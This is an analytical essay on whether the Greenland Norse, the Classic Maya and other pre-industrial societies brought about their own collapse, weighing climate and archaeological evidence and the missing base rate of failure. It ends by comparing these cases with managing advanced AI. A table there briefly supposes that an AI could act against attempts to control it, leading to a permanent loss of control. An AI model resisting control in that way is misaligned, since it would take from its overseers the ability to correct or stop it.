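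The Norse caused some local erosion, may have wiped out the nearest walruses, and came to depend increasingly on one hunt and one export. The erosion was too limited to explain the end of the settlements, and the overhunting is uncertain. The dependence was real, but it became dangerous because storms worsened and European buyers lost interest. It is hard to justify more than about a one-in-five chance that hazards of their own making were the main cause. Even if they were, "choice" may be the wrong word, because the Eastern Settlement might have ended in the fourteenth century if the Norse had not turned to seals. In terms of Diamond's four stages, they mostly failed to foresee their problems, and nobody in Greenland could have foreseen the Black Death or the Barents Sea trade.

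Dugmore and colleagues describe a Norse community that noticed a danger, worked together and survived it, but in a way that left them more exposed to the next one. This makes their case harder to dismiss than that of a society that refused to adapt, whose fate others could hope to escape by being less stubborn. More willingness to change would not obviously have helped the Norse. They would have needed to keep other sources of food and trade going even when those were less productive, and a community with a few hundred hunters had little labour to spare for that.

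This also affects how a forecaster should read a record of success. By 1380, the Eastern Settlement had survived four centuries of hard winters, a volcanic disruption and a cooling climate, and its population was near its highest ever. A forecaster counting the dangers it had managed would have concluded that it was doing well, and would have counted its growing reliance on the seal hunt, if at all, as one of its successes.

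## Did the Maya cause the abandonment of their cities?

Maya kings recorded wars, marriages and accessions on stone monuments, with dates that scholars can match to particular days in the modern calendar. *Development and Disintegration of Maya Political Systems in Response to Climate Change* (Kennett et al., 2012) reports that rulers put up dated monuments in at least 39 centres between 750 and 775 CE. The number of such centres fell by half between 800 and 825, and the custom died out in about 1000.

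People left the southern lowlands more slowly than their kings did, over centuries, and some farmers stayed on in the countryside around abandoned cities. Demarest, an archaeologist at Vanderbilt University, stresses that only the lowland city-states ended, especially those in the south, while Maya civilisation continued elsewhere. Uxmal and Chichén Itzá, in the drier north, were growing as southern cities declined. According to *Ancient Lowland Maya neighborhoods*, later Maya centres also had large populations, with more collective government than before. *Maya Postclassic persistence in the Birds of Paradise Wetland Fields, Belize* describes a community that stayed in place while the region's big cities failed. Its people built raised structures of earth, stone and wood, close to fish, game and water.

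The southern lowlands therefore collapsed by Diamond's definition, and on a far larger scale than Greenland. The dispute is over how much of the collapse the Maya caused.

### The case for self-inflicted ruin

Diamond relies partly on Copán, a city in what is now Honduras. In a passage quoted by Proyect (2005), he says people began to settle Copán's hillsides by about 650. At the peak, 41 per cent of the population lived on the slopes, but they farmed them for only about a century before retreating to the valley. Diamond thinks the soil had washed away, and he cites the buried foundations of buildings on the valley floor as evidence.

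Residents of Tikal, one of the largest Maya cities, depended on reservoirs in the dry season. *Molecular genetic and geochemical assays reveal severe contamination of drinking water reservoirs* reports that mud from two of the largest reservoirs contains high levels of mercury and phosphate, along with traces of bacteria that can produce deadly toxins. In an earlier study, Lentz and others concluded that extensive paving and forest clearing probably made a drying trend worse. Popular Archaeology's *Drought and Ancient Maya Practices Spelled Collapse of Tikal, Says Study* reports that by the mid-ninth century the city was short of food and water, and only a few people remained around the last water holes.

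The kings appear to have made matters worse. Inscriptions from the late eighth century describe rivalry for status, shifting alliances and frequent war. Kennett and colleagues found that the share of recorded events involving war rose most clearly between 780 and 800. Rulers at several large cities were commissioning monuments faster than ever only a few decades before their dynasties ended.

The pollution at Tikal is a clear example of a self-created hazard, but it comes from one city. Soil erosion was more widespread, and it began very early. FAMSI (2005), a foundation for Mesoamerican research, describes a sediment core from the Mirador Basin in northern Guatemala in which the first large pulse of eroded soil dates to about 1400 BC, when few people lived there. The Maya damaged their soil for more than two thousand years before the Classic cities fell, so erosion alone can't explain the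 timing.

### Three records of drought

Researchers have looked for evidence of past droughts in caves and lakes. Some oxygen atoms are slightly heavier than others, and rain in this region contains a higher proportion of the heavier atoms when little rain falls. Rainwater that seeps into a cave leaves some of its oxygen in the stalagmites it builds, so their layers record past rainfall.

Kennett and colleagues estimated past rainfall from the oxygen in a stalagmite from Yok Balum Cave in southern Belize, 1.5 kilometres from a Classic Maya town. They took more than 4,200 measurements, about one per half-year, and used uranium decay to date the stalagmite at forty points. They found unusually heavy rain between 440 and 660, when many royal dynasties began and the population grew. A long drying trend followed, with a drought from 820 to 870 and a worse one from 1020 to 1100. The stalagmite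 also shows a sixteenth-century drought that is confirmed by written records, which is a good reason to trust the method. But the team could not show a statistically significant match with older climate records from the region, because the dates of those records are too uncertain.

The stalagmite is better evidence of when rain failed than of how much was lost. Evans and colleagues (2018), in *Quantification of drought during the collapse of the classic Maya civilization*, estimated the loss using sediment from Lake Chichancanab in northern Yucatán. When the lake shrank in a drought, the mineral gypsum settled on its bed and trapped lake water in its crystals. Water containing lighter forms of oxygen and hydrogen evaporates more easily, so a high proportion of the heavier forms in the crystals indicates drought, as the University of Cambridge explains. The team put these proportions into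 a model of the lake and concluded that annual rainfall had fallen by 41 to 54 per cent, and by as much as 70 per cent in the worst spells.

Annual rainfall totals still don't show whether the summer rains arrived, which is what matters most to a maize farmer. *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* (James, Carolin and colleagues, 2025) uses a stalagmite that grew in visible yearly layers about a millimetre thick. The team took around twelve samples from each layer, enough to separate the wet season from the dry. They found eight droughts between 871 and 1021 in which the wet season was unusually dry for at least three years in a row. The longest lasted thirteen years, from 929 to 942, give or take six years. No drought in the region's written records from 1500 to 1900 lasted more than ten.

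A drought like that could ruin a city even if it was well governed. James and colleagues cite an estimate that several years without normal rain would cut the number of edible plant species available by 89 per cent. Maize, beans and squash would all fail. After droughts in colonial times, famine killed between a fifth and a half of the Maya population of Yucatán, though they were also living under Spanish rule.

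Unpredictable rain could also do harm. Maya farmers burned their fields in the dry season and planted just before the rains, so they had to guess when the rains would start. *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* argues that this became harder in the southern lowlands between 600 and 900, and that political institutions had no way to cope. If kings claimed credit for good harvests, they could also have lost their authority after a run of wrong guesses.

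### Did the droughts come at the right time?

James told The Art Newspaper (2025) that the new record "helps prove that drought was a part of the complex sociopolitical decline". That is a fair claim for the north, but his stalagmite record begins in 871, when many southern kings had already fallen, and the cave is at the other end of the peninsula. For the southern cities we depend mainly on Kennett's record from Belize. The table compares the two rainfall records with the political events that the same two teams describe.

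| Years CE | Rainfall | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| 440–660 | Unusually wet in Belize | Many dynasties begin; populations grow |
| 760–800 | A dry interval in a longer drying trend | The first southern kingdoms break up |
| 800–825 | The drying trend continues | Half the centres stop putting up dated monuments |
| 820–870 | Long drought in Belize | Royal rule goes on disintegrating in the south |
| 929–942 | Thirteen poor wet seasons in Yucatán | Uxmal's political system ends in about 950 |
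| 1020–1100 | The driest period in 2,000 years in Belize | Chichén Itzá declines |

About half the centres had already stopped carving dates when the long drought of the ninth century started. The dates from the cave are uncertain by up to 17 years, so the drought may have begun a little earlier, but hardly before the first kingdoms broke up. Kennett and colleagues blame the milder drying that preceded it, which they think reduced harvests and set the cities against each other. Their count of wars fits this explanation only loosely. Wars became more common in a dry spell between 640 and 660 but peaked in the following forty years, which were wetter. The team calls this a lag, which it might be, but kings might also have fought for reasons unrelated to the drying.

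The 820–870 drought more plausibly explains why the southern kingdoms did not recover than why they began to decline. A city that had lost a war or a dynasty in 790 might have rebuilt in ordinary weather, as others had before it.

Another puzzle is why the wetter south collapsed first while the drier north grew. *Drought, agricultural adaptation, and sociopolitical collapse in the Maya Lowlands* (Douglas and colleagues, 2015) uses leaf wax from two lakes, one in each region, to argue that the south dried out more. Dunning and colleagues (2012) argue that terrain mattered too, and that the high interior of the peninsula was much more prone to collapse than the areas around it. People who live far above the water table depend on stored rain, which can run out in a drought.

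Even two northern cities with much the same weather fared differently. Uxmal stood in fertile hills with no permanent water within reach, and its last dated monument is from 907, during a series of droughts. Chichén Itzá also suffered, then recovered and flourished into the late 900s. James and colleagues suggest that trade and tribute from a wide area helped it survive. Drought alone doesn't explain this contrast, so what people did and where they built must have made some difference.

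### Could clearing the forest have stopped the rain?

If the Maya caused the drought, the two explanations would become one. A maize field is lighter than a forest, so when farmers replace trees with maize, the land reflects more sunlight and less water evaporates from it. Fewer rain clouds then form. The climate scientist Ben Cook describes this mechanism in State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site, which credits Diamond with popularizing the idea.

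Oglesby and colleagues, in *Collapse of the Maya* (2010), were the first to test whether deforestation could have reduced rainfall in the Maya lands, using a climate simulation. When they removed every tree from the region in the simulation, wet-season rainfall fell by 15 to 30 per cent.

That is a large effect, but it is smaller than the fall of 41 to 54 per cent that Evans and colleagues estimate. Total clearance would account for between 28 per cent (15 ÷ 54) and 73 per cent (30 ÷ 41) of that loss. The comparison is rough because one figure is for the wet season and the other is for the whole year. It also favours the theory, because it assumes that the Maya cleared everything, which nobody has shown.

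The later droughts are a bigger problem for the idea that the Maya caused the drought by clearing land. The driest period in the Belize record began in 1020, after most of the southern cities had emptied and trees had started to grow back over their fields. Another long drought followed in the sixteenth century. Kennett and colleagues attribute most of the variation in rainfall to El Niño and to shifts in the tropical rain belt, which Maya farmers could not have influenced. Clearing land may well have made the ninth-century drought worse, but similar droughts evidently happened without it.

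The two explanations can also combine even if farmers didn't change the weather. *Classic Period collapse of the Central Maya Lowlands* (Turner and Sabloff, 2012) argues that the Maya had altered so much land, and used it so heavily, that they were already under stress when the climate turned drier. At about the same time, merchants began to send goods by sea around the peninsula instead of overland across it, so inland cities lost trade. Conflict increased, rulers lost control, and people chose to leave.

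Unlike the others, their account helps explain why so few people came back. The forest recovered, and wetter years returned. If hunger had been the only reason to leave, farmers could have resettled some of the best land within a few generations. But they had less reason to return once the interior no longer lay on a trade route. ASU News' *Multiple factors, including climate change, led to ancient Maya collapse* lists the change of route among the human-made causes. But the people of Tikal did not choose that change, just as the Greenlanders did not choose to have Europe buy its ivory from Russia.

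The account is hard to test because it involves land, climate, trade and war, so almost any new finding at one city will fit some version of it.

### Copán and Itzan

Two cores of lake and bog mud cast doubt on the simpler explanations. The first is from Copán, where the case for deforestation had looked strongest. In 1988 Abrams and Rue used pollen from a local core to argue that the residents had stripped their forest. Cameron McNeil and others re-examined the question in 2010. *Deforestation* (2011), a blog post on the dispute, explains that the oldest mud in the earlier core dates from about 1010 CE, at least a century after Copán's collapse, so it could not show what happened before the collapse.

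McNeil's team found a core that went back nearly three thousand years. It showed that the heaviest forest clearance happened in about 900 BCE, long before there was a city. Between 400 and 900 CE, as the city grew and then failed, the forest expanded, and tree pollen rose to 60 to 71 per cent of all pollen. The residents seem to have looked after their trees during the period when, in Diamond's account, they were destroying them.

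In *The Maya Forest*, a commentary published with the study, Fedick (2010) agrees that the people of Copán did not foolishly strip their forest, but notes that pollen evidence has limits. Wind can carry pollen a long way, and pollen from a pond doesn't show whether the trees around it were wild forest or orchards. *Forest change in the northern Yucatan lowlands* (2026) also says that researchers need to understand better how the pollen in a lake reflects the forest nearby. More forest across the valley doesn't rule out bad erosion on particular hillsides, either. Still, the Copán finding removes the best evidence that a Maya city ran out of trees.

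The second core is from Itzan, in the south-western lowlands, close to where the first kingdoms broke up. Gwinneth, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for highly variable land use but a stable climate*, measured four things in the mud of its lake:

- a chemical trace of human faeces, as a guide to population
- compounds left by burning, as a guide to land clearance
- carbon in leaf wax, which differs between maize and trees
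- hydrogen in leaf wax, which reflects rainfall

Burning and maize growing peaked around 50 CE. In the Classic period more people lived around the lake but burned less, probably because they farmed more productively. Then, between roughly 810 and 950, the traces of people and fire dropped abruptly, but the hydrogen barely changed. Over the whole record it varied less than half as much as at Lake Salpetén, the southern lake 95 kilometres away where Douglas had found severe drying. Douglas worked on both studies, so differences in method between laboratories are unlikely to explain the contrast. Gwinneth and colleagues think mountains near Itzan kept its rain more reliable.

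Neither simple explanation fits Itzan, because people left without a detectable local drought and eight centuries after the worst of the burning. Biogeosciences' summary of the study (2025) concludes that social, political or regional causes were more likely than local drought. The paper itself allows drought a larger possible role, because a city could fail when its neighbours did. Refugees, wars and broken trade from drier districts could all have affected Itzan while it still had rain.

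The team also sampled the core only every 50 to 100 years. A drought as long as the thirteen-year one in Yucatán could fall entirely between two samples, and even the fifty-year drought in Belize might appear in only one. The core is good evidence against a lasting change in Itzan's climate, but much weaker evidence against a short, disastrous drought.

### Whose failure was it?

No single ruler governed the Maya lowlands. Dozens of kings ruled separate cities, made alliances and fought one another. Rapa Nui was one small island, and the Norse of the Eastern Settlement could at least organise a seal hunt together, but no person or council could decide how the Maya as a whole managed their hazards.

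A king in about 780 might have seen that war was wearing everyone out. But if he stopped fighting, his rivals might take his fields and captives, and if he stopped putting up monuments, he might look weak to nobles who could change sides. This is the tragedy of the commons again, with cities instead of families. Each king could be acting sensibly while the network of cities became more fragile. Ostrom's conditions for escaping the tragedy include trust and enforceable rules, which would have been hard to establish among rulers who captured one another in war.

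The farmers often decided to leave. Early cities had more disease and more competition for land than the countryside, as Leachman (2025) notes in *Why Classic Maya cities rose and fell*. A family that left a city short of water and a demanding king, and settled near a river, had handled its own danger fairly well, but its departure still counts towards the collapse. We don't know how many families managed this.

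If Chichén Itzá survived the droughts on tribute, the people who supplied it had less to eat in those years, which could have contributed to the failure of other cities.

The choice of unit also affects the base rate. In the invented tally from earlier, people managed ten dangers and three past societies destroyed themselves. If the Maya count as one failure, the rate is 3 in 13, or 23 per cent. If each of the 39 centres counts separately, there are 41 failures in 51 cases, or 80 per cent. The second figure is plainly wrong, because cities that shared droughts, trade routes and wars did not fail independently. But counting the Maya as a single failure isn't obviously right either, because some cities coped for a century longer than others.

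Whether a hazard counts as self-created depends on which group is treated as the society. A Maya city defeated by a neighboring kingdom fell to an outside invader, as Carthage did, but the same war was a self-created hazard for the Maya as a whole.

### How much of the collapse counts

When causes make each other worse, we can't divide the blame into shares, such as 40 per cent for the Maya and 60 per cent for the climate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city would have lost 20 per cent of its people to drought alone, 10 per cent to overused land and constant war alone, and 80 per cent to all three together. Better management would have saved 60 per cent of the population, and better rain would have saved 70 per cent. Those figures add up to 130 per cent, far more than the 80 per cent lost.

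There seems to be about a one in six chance that forest clearance and soil loss, both hazards of the Maya's own making, were alone the main cause of the abandonment, meaning that the southern cities would probably have survived without them. The evidence from Copán and Itzan counts against this explanation, and the damage began too early to fit it, although Tikal shows that some cities did pollute or overuse resources they depended on.

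If war and rivalry between kings count as well, the chance that the Maya caused the abandonment rises to roughly even. The first kingdoms broke up before the long drought, during wars that the kings recorded, and earlier Maya cities had survived dry centuries by reorganising. But the drought was severe enough that it would have strained any farming society, and the kings may have been fighting over harvests that were already shrinking.

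Both numbers are uncertain because they rest on a handful of caves and lakes, in a region where one place could have had a severe drought while another 95 kilometres away had none. A core from the south-west with a sample for every few years of the record could change both numbers a lot, since it would show whether there was a drought where the first kingdoms failed.

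## How often did pre-industrial societies fail, once those that coped are counted?

Even if the Rapanui, the Greenland Norse and the Maya each ruined themselves, as the popular stories claim, a forecaster couldn't use those cases alone to work out how often societies do this. To estimate a base rate, they would need to count both the failures and all the societies that faced the same hazard, and the famous stories cover only failures.

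### Three out of how many?

The failure rate for forest clearance depends on how many societies cleared most of their forest and coped, as well as on the three that collapsed. If no others cleared that much, the rate would be 3 in 3, or 100 per cent. If seven others did and coped, it would be 3 in 10, or 30 per cent, and if 297 did, it would be 3 in 300, or 1 per cent. The three collapses are the same in each case, so further excavation on Easter Island could not tell us which rate is right.

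Choosing cases by how they ended, known as *selection on the outcome*, makes the failure rate among them uninformative. A list of famous collapses has this problem because it leaves out the societies that coped. Gates's critics accuse him of the opposite error, leaving out the failures.

Selection can also make a cause look more dangerous than it is. The people in all three stories cleared forest before they declined, but almost everyone who farmed in wooded country cleared forest too. In the version with 300 societies, clearance comes before every collapse, yet 99 per cent of the societies that cleared their forest survived.

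Societies that cope are hard to count because they leave little to notice. *Bucking the trend* (Plunkett and Swindles, 2022) describes a remote upland site in the north of Ireland where people continued to live through the climate swings of the last thousand years. The hazard there was the climate, but communities that coped with damage they caused themselves are probably just as easy to overlook.

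Some failures are obscure too. *Unbalanced social–ecological acceleration led to state formation failure in early medieval Poland* describes a state that intensified its economy and land use at an unprecedented pace in the tenth century, then collapsed because its elite never built the political and economic networks it needed. We therefore don't know the number of failures or the total number of cases.

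### Four societies that coped

Diamond's *Collapse: How Societies Choose to Fail or Succeed* gives a good deal of space to the successes. Four of them managed hazards much like those in the three collapse stories.

Tikopia is a Pacific island of less than five square kilometres, where about 1,200 people lived when the anthropologist Raymond Firth visited in 1928. By then, people had lived there for almost 3,000 years. The first settlers burned forest for gardens and depleted the seabirds and shellfish by eating them. Their descendants gradually turned nearly the whole island into an orchard of coconut and breadfruit trees, with yams and other crops growing in their shade. In about 1600 they killed all their pigs, which rooted up gardens and ate several times as much food as they provided.

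The Tikopians also limited their population. Firth learned of contraception, abortion, infanticide, younger sons who never married, and young men who put out to sea with little hope of reaching land. According to oral tradition, after a bay silted up and its fish died, one group of islanders wiped out a second and later drove a third into the sea. If a forecaster counts Tikopia as a success, that success includes these methods.

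Japan nearly ran out of timber in the seventeenth century. Peace under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought a boom in building castles and towns, and rebuilding the capital after a fire destroyed half of it in 1657 took still more wood. By about 1710, loggers had cut most of the forest they could reach on the three main islands. From the 1660s the government restricted who could cut what. Officials made inventories of individual trees, guards inspected timber on the roads and rivers, and a person's rank determined which wood he could build with. Landowners and villages later began planting trees as a slow-growing crop. The population grew only from 26.1 million in 1721 to 27.2 million in 1828.

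Japan shifted some of the pressure on its land elsewhere. The Japanese ate more fish and traded for food and skins with the Ainu of Hokkaido, who depleted their own salmon and deer to supply them. The Tokugawa government fell in 1868, so a count of fallen regimes would include it, even though Japan still has its forests.

Farmers in the highlands of New Guinea have worked the same valleys for about 7,000 years. As they cleared the slopes, wood became scarce and the soil grew poorer. About 1,200 years ago, judging by pollen from local swamps, they began to plant casuarina trees, which grow fast, provide good timber and firewood, and add nitrogen to the soil. They had no king or government, so villagers made decisions through long discussions, and useful practices spread because neighbours copied them.

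They also knew things that outsiders didn't. Diamond describes a European adviser who was shocked to see drainage ditches running straight down a steep garden, and persuaded the villagers to dig them across the slope instead. Water built up behind the new ditches, and the garden slid into the river.

Iceland is the least clear-cut success. Norse settlers cut down most of its woodland, and about half the original soil has since washed or blown away. The Icelanders gave up most of their pigs and goats, abandoned farms on the worst ground, agreed how many sheep each farmer could send to the shared upland pasture, and came to live largely by selling dried fish. Their society survived on a badly damaged island, so Iceland counts as a success only if failure means losing the society rather than the soil.

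Diamond thinks people can manage their environment from below in a small society, where everyone knows the whole territory, or from above in a large one with a strong ruler. The Maya had neither. The idea is plausible, and the successes help test ideas like it, because a comparison needs both successes and failures.

Diamond's seven societies can't be used to estimate a base rate. Three of the seven failed, or 43 per cent, but Diamond chose the other four because they succeeded. Similarly, a doctor who compares three people who have a disease with four who don't may learn something about its cause, but not how common it is in the population.

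A better method is to choose cases by the hazard they faced. Diamond and the archaeologist Barry Rolett did something like this in 2004, when they graded how much forest 69 Pacific islands had lost before Europeans came. Easter Island was among the worst, largely because it was dry, cool and remote. But they measured only forest loss, and the evidence from Easter Island suggests that an island can lose its forest without losing most of its people.

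### Hundreds of states

With larger datasets, researchers don't have to rely on a few famous cases. Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and others used Kemp's MOROS list for their 2023 study of ageing states. They borrowed *survival analysis* from medicine, where researchers use it to measure how the risk of death changes with age. At each age, they compared the number of states that ended with the number that had lasted that long. If 200 states reach the age of 100 and two end in the next year, the risk at that age is 1 per cent a year.

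Their sample contained 324 pre-modern states. According to *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024), they also used 291 political units from Seshat, a database that archaeologists and historians maintain. In both datasets, a state's risk of ending rose for two centuries and then levelled off. The Seshat result is not a fully independent check, because Kemp used Seshat as one of his sources for MOROS.

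The finding contradicts a rule of thumb in *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting collapse. The rule is that the longer a human institution has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue, so an old state should be safer than a young one. According to Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, the finding also differs from an earlier study of 42 empires, which found the same risk at age 20 as at age 200.

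We can use these lifespans to estimate how often governments end for any reason, but that is not a base rate for societal collapse. If states last 326 years on average, the figure in Kemp's book, and the risk is the same every year, the chance of ending in any given century is 1 − e^(−100/326), or about 26 per cent. Kemp counts Rome's change from republic to empire as an ending, along with Chinese dynasties that fell to a coup.

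Scheffer's team did not measure self-created hazards either. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* lists environmental damage and growing inequality among the mechanisms that could make older states fragile. These are suggested reasons for the rise in the curve, which the team calculated from dates alone. The data don't distinguish a state that ruined its fields from one that lost a war at the same age.

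The three famous cases are probably not in the sample. Kemp left thirty candidates out of MOROS, including the Maya and Rapa Nui, because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. He also excluded peoples without a state, which presumably rules out the farmers of Norse Greenland.

### Falls in population

A study of population comes closer to showing what happened to ordinary people. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) reanalysed radiocarbon dates from sixteen regions on six continents, covering 30,000 years. They used the number of dates as a guide to the number of people, as was done for Rapa Nui. They fitted a curve of steady growth to each region's dates and found 154 downturns, or periods when the number of dates fell significantly below the curve. The median downturn lasted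 98 years.

They measured the depth of each downturn with a score they call resistance:

resistance = 1 − 2(b − x) / (b + (b − x))

Here b is the starting level of activity and x is the lowest level. A score of 1 means no fall, and 0 means a fall to nothing. Downturns that the team attributes to climate have a median score of 0.65, equivalent to a fall of about 21 per cent. In about a third of all downturns, activity dropped by more than half. Recovery was often incomplete, but in roughly 40 per cent of cases the population was back to nine-tenths of its old level when the downturn ended.

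Riris and colleagues' main finding is that populations with more frequent downturns withstood later ones better and recovered faster. Farmers and herders had more downturns than hunters and fishers. The researchers suggest that survivors learned from each setback, for example about their land or which neighbours would help.

The result may partly follow from how they measured frequency. They divided a downturn's place in its region's sequence by the downturn's length. A region's fifth downturn therefore scores 100 per thousand years if it lasted fifty years, but only 10 if it lasted five hundred. Short downturns also have less time to become deep, so societies would tend to look as if they resisted them well even if nobody had learned anything.

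The case of the Pueblo maize farmers of the American Southwest suggests the opposite. Resilience reports that they had crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and that each recovery was slower than the last. Both findings can be right, since one describes a single people over six centuries and the other compares regions over thousands of years. Still, the Pueblo case is a reason to doubt that practice always helps.

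The 154 downturns can't provide the missing base rate either. Riris and colleagues left out regions where earlier researchers had reported no downturn, so they too selected on the outcome. They define a downturn as a shortfall against expected growth, and in three regions 39 per cent of the downturns ended with more activity than they began with. They found no clear cause for 65 of the 154. They sorted the rest into environmental, cultural and mixed causes, which doesn't separate droughts from fields that farmers had exhausted.

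### Crises that did not end in collapse

Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023) describe a third collection, the Crisis Database, in *Navigating polycrisis*. They scored 169 past crises on thirteen possible consequences, including civil war, mass death, the assassination of rulers and the break-up of the state. Some societies suffered many of these at once, and a few suffered none.

The most useful comparisons are between societies that faced the same hardship. Several Mesoamerican cities thrived during the droughts that contributed to the Maya collapse. England and France both had upheavals in the middle of the cold seventeenth century, but France had most of its revolutions between 1789 and 1870, when the climate was milder.

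Even the same state could respond differently to similar shocks. The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1911, got through serious droughts and famines in its first half with little unrest because officials kept public granaries and sent food where people needed it. The shocks of the nineteenth century were about as bad, but by then population growth had left less land per farmer, and corrupt officials had let the granaries decay. Too many educated men were also competing for too few government posts, and one who had repeatedly failed the examinations for them led the Taiping rebellion, often described as the bloodiest civil war in history.

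Hoyer and colleagues explain such differences by three pressures that build up over decades: falling living standards, competition within the elite, and a government that is running out of money and authority. All three are largely of a society's own making, so this collection comes closest to the category we want. But the team uses them to explain how badly an outside shock or a political crisis turns out. It doesn't list hazards that societies created and count how many societies brought them under control.

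The database also includes only crises. If officials stored enough grain to keep a bad harvest from becoming a famine, historians may have recorded nothing that would qualify. We could use the database to estimate what share of crises ended in collapse, but the share of hazards that did so would be lower by an unknown amount.

Its definition of coping is also generous. It includes the Ottoman Empire because the state survived the droughts and rebellions of the late sixteenth century, even though parts of the empire lost at least half their people between the 1580s and the 1630s. Anatolia could reasonably count as a failure by Diamond's definition of collapse.

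### Did people fail, or just move?

In *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, specialists on many of Diamond's cases argue that he mistakes change and migration for failure. A review on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, also titled *Questioning Collapse* (2010), summarises their objections to three of his main terms: collapse, success and choice.

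*Questioning Collapse*, a response to Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, objects to the word "collapse" because the Rapanui and millions of Maya are alive today. It objects to "success" partly because the label depends on the period and borders considered. The historian J. R. McNeill points out that the Greenland Norse lasted longer than any of the modern societies on Diamond's list of successes. The book also argues that Dutch farming looks sustainable only if we ignore the land in Brazil that grows fodder for Dutch animals. Finally, it argues that a society can't choose anything, because it consists of people who want different things and often get results that none of them intended.

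Diamond replied in *Nature* with a review of their book. He found it senseless to call a society "heart-warmingly resilient" if most of its people vanished, or if it lost writing, government and great art for centuries. He thought the first decline was serious enough to be called a collapse and to need explaining, even where a complex society eventually returned. He accused the contributors of preferring a cheerful message to the facts.

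iMediaEthics' *Nature (Journal) responds to charge* reports a complaint that Diamond's review of *Questioning Collapse* did not make it clear enough that the book attacked his work. The journal's books editor answered that the review had identified Diamond as the author of *Collapse* and made his position plain. McAnany, Yoffee and colleagues (2010), in *From the Editors of Questioning Collapse*, then disputed his facts. They said, for example, that a study of Norse skeletons gave no evidence that the Greenlanders had starved. Their main point was that many people survived these supposed collapses, and some flourished, under new political arrangements.

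Diamond has the stronger argument about what "collapse" means. His definition never required everybody to die, so it isn't refuted by the fact that Maya people are alive today. Organikos' *Resilience, or Failure?* (2011) notes that his critics use a stricter meaning, the complete end of a political system and the civilisation around it. When they say that collapse in this sense hardly ever happens, they are denying something he didn't claim. The reviewer at Savage Minds, a departmental colleague of one contributor, is persuaded by most of the critics' book but considers this part of the dispute a matter of interpretation.

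The critics have a stronger case about migration. Hoyer and colleagues describe Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico that shrank during a dry period in the ninth century. Other settlements in the same valley grew at the time, including some in its driest parts. Residents had apparently left the city, where the elite were building themselves bigger houses. Archaeologists who excavated only the hilltop would see a collapse rather than people solving a problem by moving. Diamond's phrase "over a wide area" is meant to exclude such cases, but it doesn't specify how wide an area.

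A forecaster's estimate of the failure rate can depend more on the definition of failure than on new archaeological evidence. The rate is close to zero if failure means the complete end of a people and its civilisation, but close to 100 per cent among ancient states if it means the end of a state. Neither rate measures what matters for self-created hazards, which is whether people brought the danger under control before it did them great harm.

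### No defensible rate

To calculate a base rate of failure, researchers would need to list societies that faced one kind of self-created hazard, such as heavy forest clearance, without first looking at how they fared. They would then need to decide what counted as failure and check that the hazard had caused it. For climate, Hoyer and colleagues similarly recommend studying all or most of the societies that went through the same cold or dry period. Nobody appears to have done this for self-created hazards. The survey of Pacific forests is a good start on the list, but it would need information on what happened to the people.

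Anyone estimating the failure rate would also have to decide how to count time. The New Guinea highlanders could count as one success or as seventy, one for each century, and the failure rate per century would be far lower than the rate per society. Some successes are also provisional. The Eastern Settlement in Greenland would have counted as a success in 1380, but it later failed.

The number of failures is almost as uncertain as the number of cases. On the odds suggested earlier, the chance that a society caused its own collapse is at most one in ten for Rapa Nui, one in five for Greenland, and one in two for the Maya if we include their wars. The expected number of self-inflicted collapses among the three is no more than about 0.8 (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5). That gives a rate of 11 per cent if the total is Diamond's seven societies and less than 0.3 per cent if it is 300, though undiscovered failures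 could raise either figure.

No defensible base rate exists at present, because forecasters have no sample from which to estimate whether past societies failed to manage their own hazards 5, 20 or 40 per cent of the time. But societies that damage their surroundings don't always destroy themselves. People on Tikopia and in the New Guinea highlands carried on for thousands of years after they began clearing the forest.

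## Does a pre-industrial failure resemble the task of managing advanced AI?

Suppose researchers did the missing count and found that a fifth of the societies that cleared most of their forest later ruined themselves. A forecaster could apply that rate to AI only if building AI is like clearing a forest in the ways that determine whether people cope. The table compares the two hazards on eight features. For each feature, the last column shows which hazard looks easier to manage on that feature alone.

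| Feature | Rapa Nui, Norse Greenland and the Maya | Advanced AI | Easier to manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the danger | Little sign that anyone foresaw it | Developers and their staff warn of it publicly | AI |
| Speed | Decades to centuries | Perhaps months or years, and hours in a single incident | The old hazards |
| Reach | One island, colony or region | Possibly the whole world | The old hazards |
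| Reversibility | Soil recovers slowly and the palms died out, but people could often move | Developers can stop a training run, but a loss of control could be permanent | The old hazards |
| Chance to learn from error | Slow results and few written records | Frequent tests and small accidents, with detailed records | AI, while accidents stay small |
| Who gains and who pays | People who used the land gained; neighbours and descendants shared the harm | Developers and customers gain; everyone shares the risk | Neither |
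| Ability to coordinate | From one small community to dozens of rival kings | A few leading companies, in rival countries | Neither |
| Whether the hazard can act | No | Yes, possibly against attempts to control it | The old hazards |

Adding up the last column would be a mistake, because reach and reversibility mostly affect how bad a failure would be, and we could never have learned that about AI from the three societies. The other six features affect whether people fail in the first place. On those, people managing AI have two advantages over the three societies, because they know about the danger and can learn from small accidents. They also have two disadvantages, because AI moves fast and can act.

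Pre-industrial failures most resemble the task of managing advanced AI in who benefits and who is harmed, a similarity that people who want to count the old cases already stress. But erosion could take generations to hurt anyone, whereas an AI disaster could come within its developers' lifetimes. That gives developers a personal reason to be careful that a chief putting up statues may not have had.

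### Deutsch on static societies

David Deutsch, a physicist at the University of Oxford, thinks the whole comparison is a fallacy. In a 2011 book he describes two television presenters who used the Easter Island statues as a backdrop. In 1973 Jacob Bronowski presented them as the work of a people who, unlike modern civilisation, had never taken the first step towards rational knowledge. In 2000 David Attenborough presented the island as a miniature Earth whose fate could be ours. Diamond agrees with Attenborough. In The New York Review of Books, he called the island's story "much more relevant to events now going on in the modern world" than tales of visiting extraterrestrials.

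Deutsch sides with Bronowski. He knows that Hunt and others dispute the ecocide thesis, but he sets the dispute aside because he thinks the comparison fails even if the thesis is true. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every society makes mistakes and meets new problems, so we need to explain why the islanders failed to correct their mistake, not why they made it.
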